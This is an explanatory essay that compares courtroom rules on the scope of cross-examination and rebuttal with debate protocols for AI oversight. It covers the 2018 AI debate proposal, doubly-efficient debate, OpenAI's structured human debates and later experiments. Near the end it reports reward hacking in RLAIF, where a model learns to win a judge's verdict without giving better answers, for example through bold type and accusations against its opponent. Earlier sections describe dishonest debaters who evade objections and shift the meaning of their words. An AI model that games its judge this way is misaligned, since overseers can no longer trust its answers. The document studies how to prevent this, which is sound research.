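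Pennsylvania uses the restrictive rule for most witnesses and a wide-open rule for parties in civil cases. The wording for parties in the Pennsylvania Code's *Rule 611. Mode and Order of Examining Witnesses and Presenting Evidence* is almost the same as that of the federal proposal Congress rejected. If Ruth herself testified about the signature, Daniel's lawyer could in principle ask her about the repayment. But the rule's comment describes older decisions in which the state's Supreme Court said a defendant may not present his defence by cross-examining the plaintiff. Repayment is a defence, so a court could use its discretion to make Daniel wait to raise it.

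Minnesota uses the restrictive rule for every witness except an accused who testifies in a criminal case. Under *Rule 611. Mode and Order of Interrogation and Presentation* (Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes), the prosecutor may cross-examine the accused on anything relevant. If the state prosecuted Daniel for forging a different document and he testified only about where he was that day, the prosecutor could ask him about other parts of the alleged crime.

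| Jurisdiction | Ordinary witness | Special treatment | Can Daniel's lawyer ask the clerk about repayment on cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal courts | Subjects of direct and credibility | None in Rule 611(b) | If the court allows it |
| Texas | Anything relevant | None in the rule | Yes |
| Maine | Anything relevant, unless the court limits it | A witness who proves only a signature | No |
| Pennsylvania | Subjects of direct and credibility | Parties in civil cases | If the court allows it |
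| Minnesota | Subjects of direct and credibility | The accused in a criminal case | If the court allows it |

### When the opponent cannot ask later

The comment in the Pennsylvania Code describes evidence outside the scope of cross-examination as "merely deferred", because the opponent may call the witness as his own. It makes an exception for the accused in a criminal case. The privilege against self-incrimination prevents the prosecutor from calling the accused, who may therefore never answer a question the court excludes on cross-examination.

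A strict rule limiting cross-examination to the subjects of direct examination gives an accused person a reason to testify narrowly. Suppose Daniel testifies at his forgery trial that he was out of town on the day the document was signed, and says nothing about the forger's tools that the police found at his house. The prosecutor could test the alibi but could not ask about the tools. In *Tucker v. United States* (1925), a federal appeals court held that an accused could keep part of a case out of cross-examination by not testifying about it on direct.

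The Advisory Committee thought that *Tucker* conflicted with a later Supreme Court description of how much of the privilege an accused gives up by testifying. It considered the extent of that waiver a constitutional question that courts should not settle as a side effect of a rule about the order of evidence. The treatise chapter published by vLex argues that prosecutors should have some leeway in cross-examining an accused, limited only by the extent of his waiver. In Pennsylvania, an accused who testifies generally about the prosecution's evidence can be cross-examined on all the related facts, while some decisions support narrower cross-examination if he testifies only on a small topic.

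Even an ordinary witness may be hard to question later. In the Illinois carrier case, the owners called the agent in rebuttal, after the carrier had finished presenting its evidence, so the carrier could no longer wait for its own turn to question the agent. Stimpson's opponents faced a similar limit. They told the trial court that they had no more evidence, and then, after Stimpson had sent his own witness home, they tried to call a Dr Jones about new facts. The trial court refused to hear Dr Jones, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

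### Why postponing a reply differs from defeating it

The table of winning replies helps a judge who cannot hear all the evidence. A rule that only changes the order of evidence cannot improve accuracy in that way. It may still help if an orderly presentation makes the evidence easier to understand, but the model doesn't include that benefit because its judge understands every argument perfectly.

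The two rules also differ in what silence implies. The judge in the model treats a missing winning reply as an admission, but under Rule 611(b) a jury has no reason to conclude that Daniel never repaid Ruth just because his lawyer did not ask the clerk about it. The lawyer may be waiting to raise the repayment in his own case, or may expect the court to sustain an objection. Because the restriction gives him an innocent reason not to ask, the jury can infer less from his silence than it could if he were free to ask.

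The closest similarity is that the first speaker's choice determines which replies are available. A builder who knows the table opens with a house that the buyer cannot answer, and a lawyer who knows Rule 611(b) can limit her direct examination so that an awkward subject does not come up during her case. In the model, the judge benefits because a builder who deserves to lose usually has no safe opening. In court, a plaintiff only gains a delay from a narrow opening, as long as the defendant can call the witness later. An accused gains more because the prosecutor may never be able to ask about the subject, and the scope rule does not make this tactic less useful to a guilty person than to an innocent one.

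The scope rule's official history contains arguments about how much the rule affects the accuracy of verdicts, but no measurements. The Advisory Committee relied on cases and on McCormick's account of courtroom disputes, and neither congressional committee cited data in its report. A mock trial could test the effect by giving two groups of jurors the same testimony. One group would hear about the repayment during the clerk's first appearance, and the other would hear about it during Daniel's case. To measure the rule's drawbacks fully, the experiment would also have to include trials in which the clerk never returned.

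### Rebuttal evidence and rebuttal experts

The limits on rebuttal evidence are closer to a restriction on replies. After the defendant has finished presenting evidence, the plaintiff may bring new evidence, but it should answer something the defendant has tried to prove. Without this limit, a plaintiff could hold back her best evidence until the defendant had little chance to respond.

In Stimpson's patent case, the railroad offered proof that other people had used his invention. Stimpson rebutted this with witnesses who had heard him describe it at an earlier date, which directly addressed the railroad's point about timing. The Supreme Court accepted their evidence because an inventor who can describe in detail how a device works shows that he already has the idea.

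The railroad tried to answer Winans by proving that the other company had paid Stimpson to settle a lawsuit rather than because it accepted his claim to the invention. Story held that this evidence was inadmissible because it did not help show who had invented the device. He also held that the railroad did not gain a right to reply to improper testimony by failing to object to it. A reply could therefore be inadmissible even when it was closely related to what a witness had said, if the witness's statement was itself improper.

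Story also mentioned a stricter limit. If Winans had given Stimpson's lawyer an unwelcome answer on this side issue, Stimpson could not have called another witness to contradict it. This limit would have barred the contradicting testimony at any stage, whereas the scope rule usually just delays a question.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(a)(2)(D)(ii) applies a similar idea to expert witnesses. Unless the parties agree otherwise or the court sets another date, they must disclose their experts at least 90 days before the trial date. A party then has 30 days after the other side's disclosure to disclose expert evidence "intended solely to contradict or rebut evidence on the same subject matter". The rebuttal expert must therefore answer the other side's expert as well as discuss the same subject.

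Suppose the buyer's expert reports that the foundations of house 2 are sinking because the builder laid them on wet clay. The builder can use the later deadline for an expert who says that the measurements are wrong or that the soil is sand, but not for one who says only that house 4 has an excellent roof. If he misses the main deadline and presents the evidence about the roof as rebuttal, the court may exclude it. Rule 37(c)(1) normally bars evidence that a party failed to disclose properly, unless the failure was harmless or well justified.

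The difficult cases again depend on how broadly a court describes the subject. The builder's expert might agree that the foundations are sinking but blame a tree that the buyer planted. That testimony is a direct answer if the subject is the cause of the sinking, but it looks more like a separate defence that the builder should have disclosed earlier if the subject is the quality of the builder's work.

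The rule resembles the model in one respect, because the other side's report determines which late replies a party may use. But the jury can still believe the buyer's expert even if the builder's expert stays within the limit. Courts also judge replies by their content, so evidence about a different house cannot qualify just because a table lists it as a reply. A court can test a rebuttal report by asking which statement in the first report each of its conclusions contradicts.

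## Replies that must point to one disputed step

The rules of a debate can require the second speaker to name the earlier statement that the reply contradicts, whereas a court that receives a rebuttal report has to work this out itself. The requirement is most useful when the first speaker makes unproved statements.

### Three named houses, one surveyor

In Glazer and Rubinstein's mistake-free debate, described in the first section, the builder names three houses as sound without calling a surveyor, and the buyer wins only by proving that one of them is defective.

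The same reasoning works for any odd number *n* of houses if the builder must name a majority of them, *m* = (*n* + 1)/2. If he deserves to win, he can name *m* sound houses. Otherwise, any *m* houses he names include a defective one, and the buyer can call that house's surveyor.

The judge therefore never makes a mistake. With 101 houses, the builder names 51, and the judge still hears at most one surveyor. The list grows with the row, but reading out house numbers takes much less time than hearing evidence about each house.

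The proof doesn't use probabilities, so the houses don't need to be independent. They don't need equal weights either. If house 1 were worth more than the other four together, the builder could name house 1.

Claims without proof also help with questions other than who has a majority. Kovařík and Carey show that debates where speakers can only reveal single facts perform badly on some questions. If the contract requires every house to be sound, an honest builder has to prove this for each house, while the buyer only has to avoid helping him. If the question is whether the number of sound houses is odd or even, the judge's estimate stays at one half until she hears about the last house. But if the builder may describe every house without proof, and either side can call any surveyor, the buyer needs to correct only one entry, and the judge can work out the answer from the list.

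Only one assumption of the original model has changed. The builder can now claim more than he can prove, so his claims may be false. The surveyors' evidence is still beyond dispute. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a related model by Lipman and Seppi (1995), in which a little provable evidence is enough for the listener to believe one party unless the other refutes him.

Under this rule, a careless speaker can lose a case he deserves to win. Suppose a builder's first four houses are sound, but he names houses 1, 2 and 5. He loses if the buyer shows that house 5 is defective, even though this doesn't prove that most of the houses are. The judge can rule for the buyer only because a builder who deserved to win could have named a list of sound houses.

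### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge directly. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss. The systems learn by playing against each other many times, as Go programs do. After training, a user can take the answer without running the debate.

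The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. If the claim is true, telling the truth should be a system's best way to win.

The full case for an answer may include far more arguments and counterarguments than a person could read. A debate follows only one line of argument. If the systems disagree, they can move to simpler and simpler disputes until they reach one the judge can settle.

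Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph that the two debaters can see and the judge cannot. Each debater may say anything but can reveal only one pixel, which the judge knows to be genuine. Alice truthfully says the photograph shows a cat and a small rectangle contains its green eye. Bob, arguing for a dog, says the green patch is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The argument continues until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. If Alice instead claims that a pixel has a certain colour and Bob doesn't reveal it, he admits that she is right.

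Irving and colleagues also tested the effect of making a debater commit to a claim at the start. Their judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. Given six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing pixels, which they could not fake. The honest debater won 74.4% of the time when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and 88.9% when the liar had to name one false digit in advance. The evidence available to both sides was the same, so the improvement came from making the liar commit to one digit.

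### What the PSPACE result means

To study debate mathematically, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. What it can decide depends on the help it gets:

- Without help, it can solve the problems in the class P.
- If a debater can give it a solution to check, it can handle the class NP. A completed sudoku is a familiar example of something that is easier to check than to find.
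- If two debaters take turns for a polynomial number of moves, it can handle PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

PSPACE contains the other two classes, and most computer scientists believe that it is larger than both. The result says that for any problem in PSPACE, a designer can choose the judge's algorithm so that Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. In symbols, the answer is yes if and only if

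∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

Here *q* is the question, *H* is the judge, Alice chooses *x*₀, *x*₂ and so on, and Bob chooses the rest. Alice needs a first statement that lets her answer whatever Bob says, at every later turn, so that the judge finally says yes. Every problem in PSPACE can take this form.

The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies the algorithm without error. Counting primes shows why the assumption about computing power matters. Suppose Alice claims to know how many of the roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers with up to 300 binary digits are prime. About 300 rounds of halving the range will reduce the dispute to a single number, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. But an honest Alice has to know the exact count, and the best method that Irving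 and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps, or about 10⁴⁵, which is more than any computer could finish.

Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They take it as a reason to hope that the debaters' abilities, rather than the judge's, will limit what debate can do.

### Ten rounds for 1,024 steps

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes *doubly-efficient* debate, in which the honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem directly, and the judge does much less. The honest debater must also be able to win against a liar with unlimited computing power.

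The simplest design by Brown-Cohen and colleagues works by repeated halving. Suppose an account has 1,024 transactions, and Alice claims that the final balance is £5,100 when it is actually £5,000. A *snapshot*, which they call a configuration, is a complete record of a computation at one moment, here the number of transactions processed and the balance. In each round, Alice gives the snapshot at the middle of the disputed stretch, and Bob chooses the half that he says is wrong. The next round covers only that half. This process is called *recursion*.

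Suppose Alice added £100 too much at transaction 700 and did everything else correctly.

| Round | Alice gives the balance after transaction | Her figure | Transactions Bob disputes | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Correct | 513–1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 768 | £100 too high | 513–768 | 256 |
| 3 | 640 | Correct | 641–768 | 128 |
| 4 | 704 | £100 too high | 641–704 | 64 |
| 5 | 672 | Correct | 673–704 | 32 |
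| 6 | 688 | Correct | 689–704 | 16 |
| 7 | 696 | Correct | 697–704 | 8 |
| 8 | 700 | £100 too high | 697–700 | 4 |
| 9 | 698 | Correct | 699–700 | 2 |
| 10 | 699 | Correct | 700 | 1 |

Transaction 700 is now the *disputed step*. The judge compares it with Alice's balances before and after, and sees that they don't match.

Alice could lie differently, for example by giving a false balance after transaction 512, but it would not help her. The disputed stretch always begins with a correct snapshot and ends with a wrong one. This is true at the start because both debaters accept the opening balance and the final one is wrong. Bob keeps it true by choosing the second half when Alice's middle snapshot is correct and the first half when it is wrong. After ten rounds, the stretch is a single step from a correct snapshot to a wrong one, and the judge can see the error.

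If Alice's original claim is true, she can give a correct snapshot every time. Whichever halves Bob chooses, the last step is correct and he loses. (The formal list of steps in the paper sends the debate into the half that Bob did not choose, but this is a slip, and the main text describes the procedure correctly.)

Doubling the number of transactions adds only one round, so a million take about 20 rounds and a billion take about 30. The judge also has to check that each snapshot is in a valid form, so her work grows with the snapshot's size, which is small for a bank balance but much larger for a program that uses a lot of memory.

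A step can also be a question of human judgement, such as whether a sentence in a contract is ambiguous. Alice and Bob both predict how a person would answer. A person answers only if that becomes the disputed step, so the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the contract. This works only if a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument step by step.

### Writing out every step

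Alice could also write out all 1,024 balances at once. Bob would then name one that does not follow from the balance before it, and the judge would check only that one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this version when the judge can read selected parts of a long record.

Without Bob, the judge would have to search for the error herself. If only one step were wrong, she would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it by checking one step at random, and she would need to check 512 steps to have an even chance.

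Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much the judge has to read. They treat a computation as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations with two inputs each. Alice writes down the result of every operation and Bob names one that is wrong. If there are 1,024 operations, the judge reads ten bits to learn which one Bob means, two for its inputs and one for its result, or 13 in total. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit.

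They also show that the judge can decide any problem that efficient debate can decide by reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the question's length. She cannot do much better, because if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, she has to read at least log₂ *n* bits. These figures count only the bits she reads, and a person may need an hour to judge one difficult step even if pointing to it takes few bits.

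Similar savings may be possible without an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single system convinces the judge, so nobody has to name a disputed step. It includes protocols for computations that consult an outside source, such as human judgement.

### Why a false whole has a false part

In the dispute about the account, Bob might have a bank statement that shows a final balance of £5,000. He can't use it in the halving debate, but he can win without it.

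Alice's breakdown of her claim is valid if the whole must be true whenever all the parts are true. So if the whole is false, at least one part is false too, and Bob always has a true objection that the rules allow. The same reasoning applies in each later round, where the disputed part becomes the new subject, until the part is small enough for the judge to check.

Restricting Bob to one part therefore rules out many of his replies but always leaves him a sufficient one. The optimal table for five houses does not guarantee him a sufficient reply, so a builder with only two sound houses can sometimes win.

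When Bob disputes transactions 513 to 1,024, he also commits to accepting Alice's balance after transaction 512. Irving and colleagues give the example of a critic who says that a long mathematical proof first goes wrong at a lemma on page 1,729. The critic has then accepted everything before that lemma, and cannot switch to an earlier line each time the other debater answers an objection. The judge might not know the mathematical terms, but she may still be able to see that the lemma follows from statements that both debaters accept.

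Bob also has to find the false part, which can be much harder than knowing that there is one. The judge then has to get the last step right. The debate can be less reliable than the judge is on a typical step, because Alice chooses where to lie. A judge who is right about 99% of steps would get about ten out of 1,024 wrong, and Alice needs only one of those to support a false answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can still work when human judgement is wrong about some questions.

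### True parts and a false conclusion

If Alice's breakdown is not valid, limiting Bob's reply to one part can make him lose a debate he should win. Suppose the builder says that most of the five houses are sound because houses 1 and 2 are sound. Both reasons are true, but the other three houses are defective. A buyer who may dispute only one of the two reasons has no reply. The builder wins even though his claim is false, as he also does in that state under the optimal table.

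The judge can prevent this by treating the inference as part of the argument too. The builder must then also claim that if two of the five houses are sound, most of them are. The buyer can dispute that claim, and the judge can see that it is false.

Suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes below 100, with 15 in the lower half and 10 in the upper half. Bob cannot dispute either of the smaller figures, because both are correct, but the judge can catch the error by adding them to get 25. A debate about an account balance needs no separate check, because each stretch of transactions starts at the balance where the previous one ended.

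It is harder to make sure that an argument in ordinary language is valid. Suppose Alice recommends a holiday in Bali because it is warm, beautiful and affordable. All of this is true, but the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob cannot raise this problem by disputing any of Alice's reasons. The judge could make Alice also claim that nothing outweighs her reasons, and Bob could then dispute that claim by mentioning the passport. But almost any fact about the trip could be a reply to such a broad claim, so requiring Bob to name a disputed step would hardly restrict him.

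Irving and colleagues suggest a similar approach for questions that depend on several lines of evidence. One debater summarises the evidence, and the other may challenge any aspect of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the judge can combine the lines of evidence by a simple operation such as addition, but they are not sure it gives the right result in general.

### Steps that are only probable

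An argument can also fail when every step is reasonable. If it has ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be true, there is only about a 35% chance that all ten are true, but Bob may not be able to show that any particular one is false. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point. Bob can then attack a weak point only if Alice has overstated her confidence in it, and the judge can account for the remaining doubts when she assesses the conclusion.

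Random processes cause a similar problem. If Alice claims that 1,024 simulated coin tosses all came up heads, the result is absurd, but any single toss could have come up heads. Irving and colleagues had no general solution to this in 2018.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) stop Alice from choosing the outcomes of coin tosses. At each step she gives only a probability of heads, such as 50%. Each debater independently supplies a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the toss is heads if the result is no higher than Alice's probability. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which leaves 0.3, so the toss is heads if Alice gave 50%. The result is random as long as at least one debater chose a number at random. Alice can now cheat only by giving a false probability, which Bob can dispute.

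Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes that estimate, several raters examine the study. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

The guarantee is weaker than in the account example. An honest debater with a true claim convinces the judge at least 60% of the time, while a liar with a false one succeeds at most 40% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the judge more reliable. The final answer must also not be too sensitive to small errors in the probabilities, because an error of a tenth of a percentage point at each of 1,024 steps could add up to a completely different answer. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of this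 sensitivity.

### Who makes the compound claim

Under the optimal table, the judge attaches a compound claim to the builder's opening, whereas in the three-house debate and in AI debate, the speaker makes the compound claim.

He can therefore choose a claim that fits the facts. A builder whose sound houses are 1, 3 and 5 has no winning opening in the table, but in the three-house debate he can name exactly those houses.

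The judge can also give the loser a better explanation. Suppose the builder names houses 1, 2 and 3 as sound, and the buyer proves that house 4 is defective. The buyer loses because three sound houses are enough, whatever the condition of house 4. Neither side has to remember a table to understand this. A winning reply is also related to the opening in the ordinary sense, because it contradicts something the builder said.

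The judge still depends on the buyer, since she believes the builder's unproven claims only because the buyer would have disproved a false one. If the buyer never replied, the builder would win every time and the judge would be wrong in 16 of the 32 states. With the optimal table, a silent buyer would lead to 15 mistakes. If she doubts that the buyer knows the houses well enough to reply, she should use the best rule for one speaker instead.

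## Structured debates with human and model debaters

The proofs about narrowing a debate to one disputed step assume that every statement has a single clear meaning and that no debater can dodge an objection. Neither assumption holds for debates in ordinary language. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI led by Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran such debates between people and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win.

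Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* why they used people to study a method meant for AI. If a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has little reason to make sure they are correct. An AI system that learns from human approval has the same incentive. A format that gets correct answers out of human experts might therefore work for AI systems too.

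### Physics puzzles and evasive debaters

In each debate, one debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a good grasp of physics but little mathematics. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same because a floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice fills the space the cube took up below the surface. Puzzles like this suited the trials because attentive judges often got them wrong while the debaters were sure of the answer.

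At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to show the transcripts to online workers and compare their accuracy with what it was before they read anything and after they read one explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers tended to rush, but the debates did not work reliably even with able, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each puzzle.

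The main problem was that debaters evaded questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater replied by asking what "the density varying" meant and added another question. The judge found it hard to keep track of which objections a debater had answered, and the two sides often just repeated their best arguments. A debater who ignores an objection in a free-text debate loses only if the judge notices and cares, whereas a buyer in the surveyors' model who fails to give a winning reply loses automatically.

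Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by arguing for their own breakdown of the problem. If the honest debater spent the whole debate attacking that breakdown, the judge never heard a better one. Barnes and colleagues therefore wanted rules that had both debaters make a case and attack the other's, writing at the same time.

### The structured rules

Each round starts with one debater defending a claim and the other objecting to it. It then goes through these steps:

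1. Each debater writes an argument made up of two to four supporting claims. The argument, including the claim or objection it supports, can be at most 250 characters long, or roughly 45 words.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. An objection can attack one claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it criticised.
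4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. The winner of that round wins the whole debate.

The rules let a debater raise many objections, but the debate follows only one. An evasive debater cannot change the subject, because the next round is about a specific claim and a specific objection to it.

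The judge reads the earlier rounds only for context. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest. A judge could then accept anything that both debaters agreed on and look for a lie instead of weighing two complicated cases.

If the debaters conceded every objection, the judge also had to assume that no other obvious objection would have succeeded. This resembles the inference in the surveyors' case that house 2 is sound because the buyer did not mention it. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this instruction was not quite right. A dishonest debater with only a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection more likely than that to succeed, so the judge needs to know how debaters choose their objections before she can infer anything from the ones they don't raise.

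They illustrate the rules with the number of primes up to 20. Suppose Alice, who is dishonest, says there are nine, and Bob says there are eight. To support her total, Alice claims that five of them are no greater than 10. Bob objects that there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Alice challenges his objection, and the next round is about the primes up to 10.

Alice now says that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". Three primes are no greater than 5, so this would give her the five she needs. But "between" is ambiguous:

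- If it includes 5, there really are two primes in the range, 5 and 7. Alice has then counted 5 twice, so her figures do not support a total of five.
- If it excludes 5, her two ranges fit together properly, but the upper one contains only one prime.

Bob has to know which meaning Alice intends before he can choose what to attack. He asks, and she says she means numbers greater than 5 and no greater than 10. He then objects that this range contains only one prime, which the judge can check by looking at five numbers.

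### Words that change meaning

Alice could cheat more successfully if she changed what she meant after seeing Bob's objection. The structured rules made this problem more obvious, because 250 characters left little room to define anything.

One physics debate was about whether water would spill from a tub when an air bubble escaped from an iceberg floating in it. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg would sink lower and displace more water, making the tub overflow. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the trapped air. The ice alone does displace more water, because more of it ends up below the surface. But the ice and air together displace no more water than before, so nothing spills.

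The dishonest debater could say he meant the ice alone when the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, and go back to meaning the ice and the air when the honest debater denied that the water would spill. Each answer sounded reasonable, and explaining the switch took more space and attention than the honest debater had. The judge could not rule against everyone who was ambiguous, because honest debaters also wrote ambiguous sentences.

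The team addressed this with copy questioning. A debater may put a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of the opponent, saved just after the opponent wrote the statement at issue. The copy has no record of which part of the argument later came under attack, so it cannot choose the most convenient meaning. The questioner may ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge only the most useful answer, so the judge spends no time on the rest.

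In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, he accepts that this displacement increases but disputes the inference that water spills. If the copy says both, he points out that the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copy gives different answers at different times, he shows the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues were less sure what would happen if the copy kept refusing to answer clearly, but they hoped the judge would hold this against the dishonest debater.

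Unlike an AI system, a human debater cannot be copied, so for debates between people the researchers proposed going back whenever a debater gave an answer that the opponent had not expected. The debater would commit to that answer, and the two would replay the debate from the point where the statement first appeared. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep asking to go back. The researchers also proposed, but had not tested, using teams of two in which one member would stay out of the room and later have to answer from the other's notes.

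In the formal theory, copy questioning extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues also worried that copy questioning could make training unstable. A dishonest debater needs to give the same answer as its copies while keeping the opponent from predicting it, but the opponent may be the same AI system. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on one.

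### True claims with a misleading implication

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described further problems and repairs. One problem was arguments like the Bali example, in which every claim is true but together they suggest something false.

Suppose Alice argues that the water level rises when the ice cube melts. She says that part of the cube is above the surface, that melting turns this part into water, and that adding water to a glass raises the water level. All three claims are true. Bob objects that ice shrinks as it melts, by just enough for the water to fit into the space the cube filled below the surface. This does not contradict any of Alice's claims.

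The repair adds to every round the question of which answer is better, given the claims made in that round. Bob can now dispute Alice's answer to this question, and the next round is about whether her three claims support her conclusion.

The added question is so broad that it hardly restricts the reply, like the claim that nothing outweighs Alice's reasons for choosing Bali. The structured format makes this less of a problem, because the new round has its own short claims and objections, and the debate again continues with only one of them. Bob can now reach a narrow dispute, though he may need an extra round to do so.

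Barnes and Christiano also changed the judge's task from deciding whether a claim was true to deciding which of two answers to the same question was better. People can argue endlessly, for example, about whether "The King of France is bald" is true or false when France has no king.

### Who chooses the disputed claim

In the bank account example, Alice made all the claims and Bob chose where to look for the error. Under the structured rules, both debaters make claims and raise objections, so several disputes may be open at once, and somebody has to choose which one decides the debate.

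In 2019, the team let the dishonest debater choose which dispute to pursue. The test was deliberately severe, since an honest debater who can win whichever dispute the opponent picks can also win if somebody else picks. But this rule takes away the honest debater's main advantage in the formal argument, the ability to lead the judge to the false step. The dishonest debater can avoid the weakest part of his own case and pick an objection to a true claim that the judge will find confusing.

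Another option is to choose at random between the two debaters' preferences, so that the honest debater's is followed half the time. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could ask the same question again whenever his preference was chosen, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could settle. Suppose the error takes ten rounds to reach and each repetition returns the debate to the start. The honest debater would have to win ten random choices in a row, which would take about 2,000 rounds on average.

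They dealt with this by deducting points for recursion. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses the next dispute. If both will, one of them is picked at random to choose. Suppose the debaters are competing for 100 points and lose two each time they choose. Alice would lose 20 points by repeating a question ten times and gain nothing. Bob has a reason to give up points if he expects to expose an error, although a large deduction would discourage him from following a long argument to its end.

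Barnes and Christiano also needed a score, rather than a win or loss, for claims about probabilities. Suppose Bob correctly says that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Alice says 99.99%. If the higher figure wins whenever the claim turns out to be true, Alice wins 98% of the time by exaggerating. A logarithmic score removes this incentive because Alice gains only about 0.03 points over Bob when the claim is true and loses about 7.6 when it is false, an average loss of about 0.12 points.

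None of these rules helps an honest debater who knows an argument is wrong but cannot find the flaw. This became the main unsolved problem in the trials.

The team used the trials to design the debate format. It ran debates, looked for tricks that worked, changed the rules and tried again. It gave up the baseline comparisons because they were slow and because it wanted a format in which honesty had an obvious advantage. The writeup gives no accuracy rate for either free-text or structured debates, so readers cannot tell from it how much the structure helped. The team also introduced several changes together and tested them mostly on its own debaters and judges. In one debate, Barnes played both sides. Trials like these can still show that a set of rules has a loophole, because that takes only one successful trick.

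### Human debates about a hidden story

A later experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), did compare debate with a baseline, but left debaters free to choose their replies. Judges answered difficult questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who had the story argued for different answers, one of them correct, and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. In the baseline, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

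Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The 19 participants, most of them members of a university debating team, acted as both debaters and judges. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the experiment found no difference between debate and consultancy.

The rules did not require debaters to answer each other, but after each round the judge could ask questions or tell a debater what he still had to show. This let the judge press an evasive debater, which a fixed transcript does not allow. Judges lost this advantage when they ended a debate early. In a third of the mistakes, the judge stopped after a single round or just after changing her mind, before either debater could respond to her final reasoning.

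The consultancy baseline may also make debate look better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that consultancy can be artificially weak when the expert has to defend an answer it would not otherwise endorse.

### Requiring models to answer, quote or narrow

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of restricting replies, though several come close. A test that isolated it would keep the questions, debaters and judges the same and change only whether a debater must attack a named step.

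*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared a single argument with no reply, an argument with a reply, and an argument with a reply and then a rebuttal by the first debater. In RLAIF, one AI system learns from the verdicts of another, and reward hacking means learning to get favorable verdicts without giving better answers.

With a deliberately weakened judge, each extra turn made the judge's verdicts hold up better during training, and the final answers were more accurate. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge came close to the accuracy of a standard judge with only one reply. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage and led the first debater to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the opponent. The experiment did not test whether a rule about the rebuttal's content would have prevented this.

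*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used a stricter rule. In 60 debates between ten models on policy questions, each rebuttal had to quote the exact claim it was answering, so any misstatement of the opponent's point would be visible. But every debate used the rule, and the policy questions had no known correct answers, so the experiment could not measure whether quoting made judges more accurate.

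It measured the debaters' confidence instead. On average, they put their chance of winning at 72.9% before seeing the opponent's case and at 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more, although two opponents cannot both be likely to win. Having to quote an objection evidently did not make the models take it seriously enough to doubt their own case.

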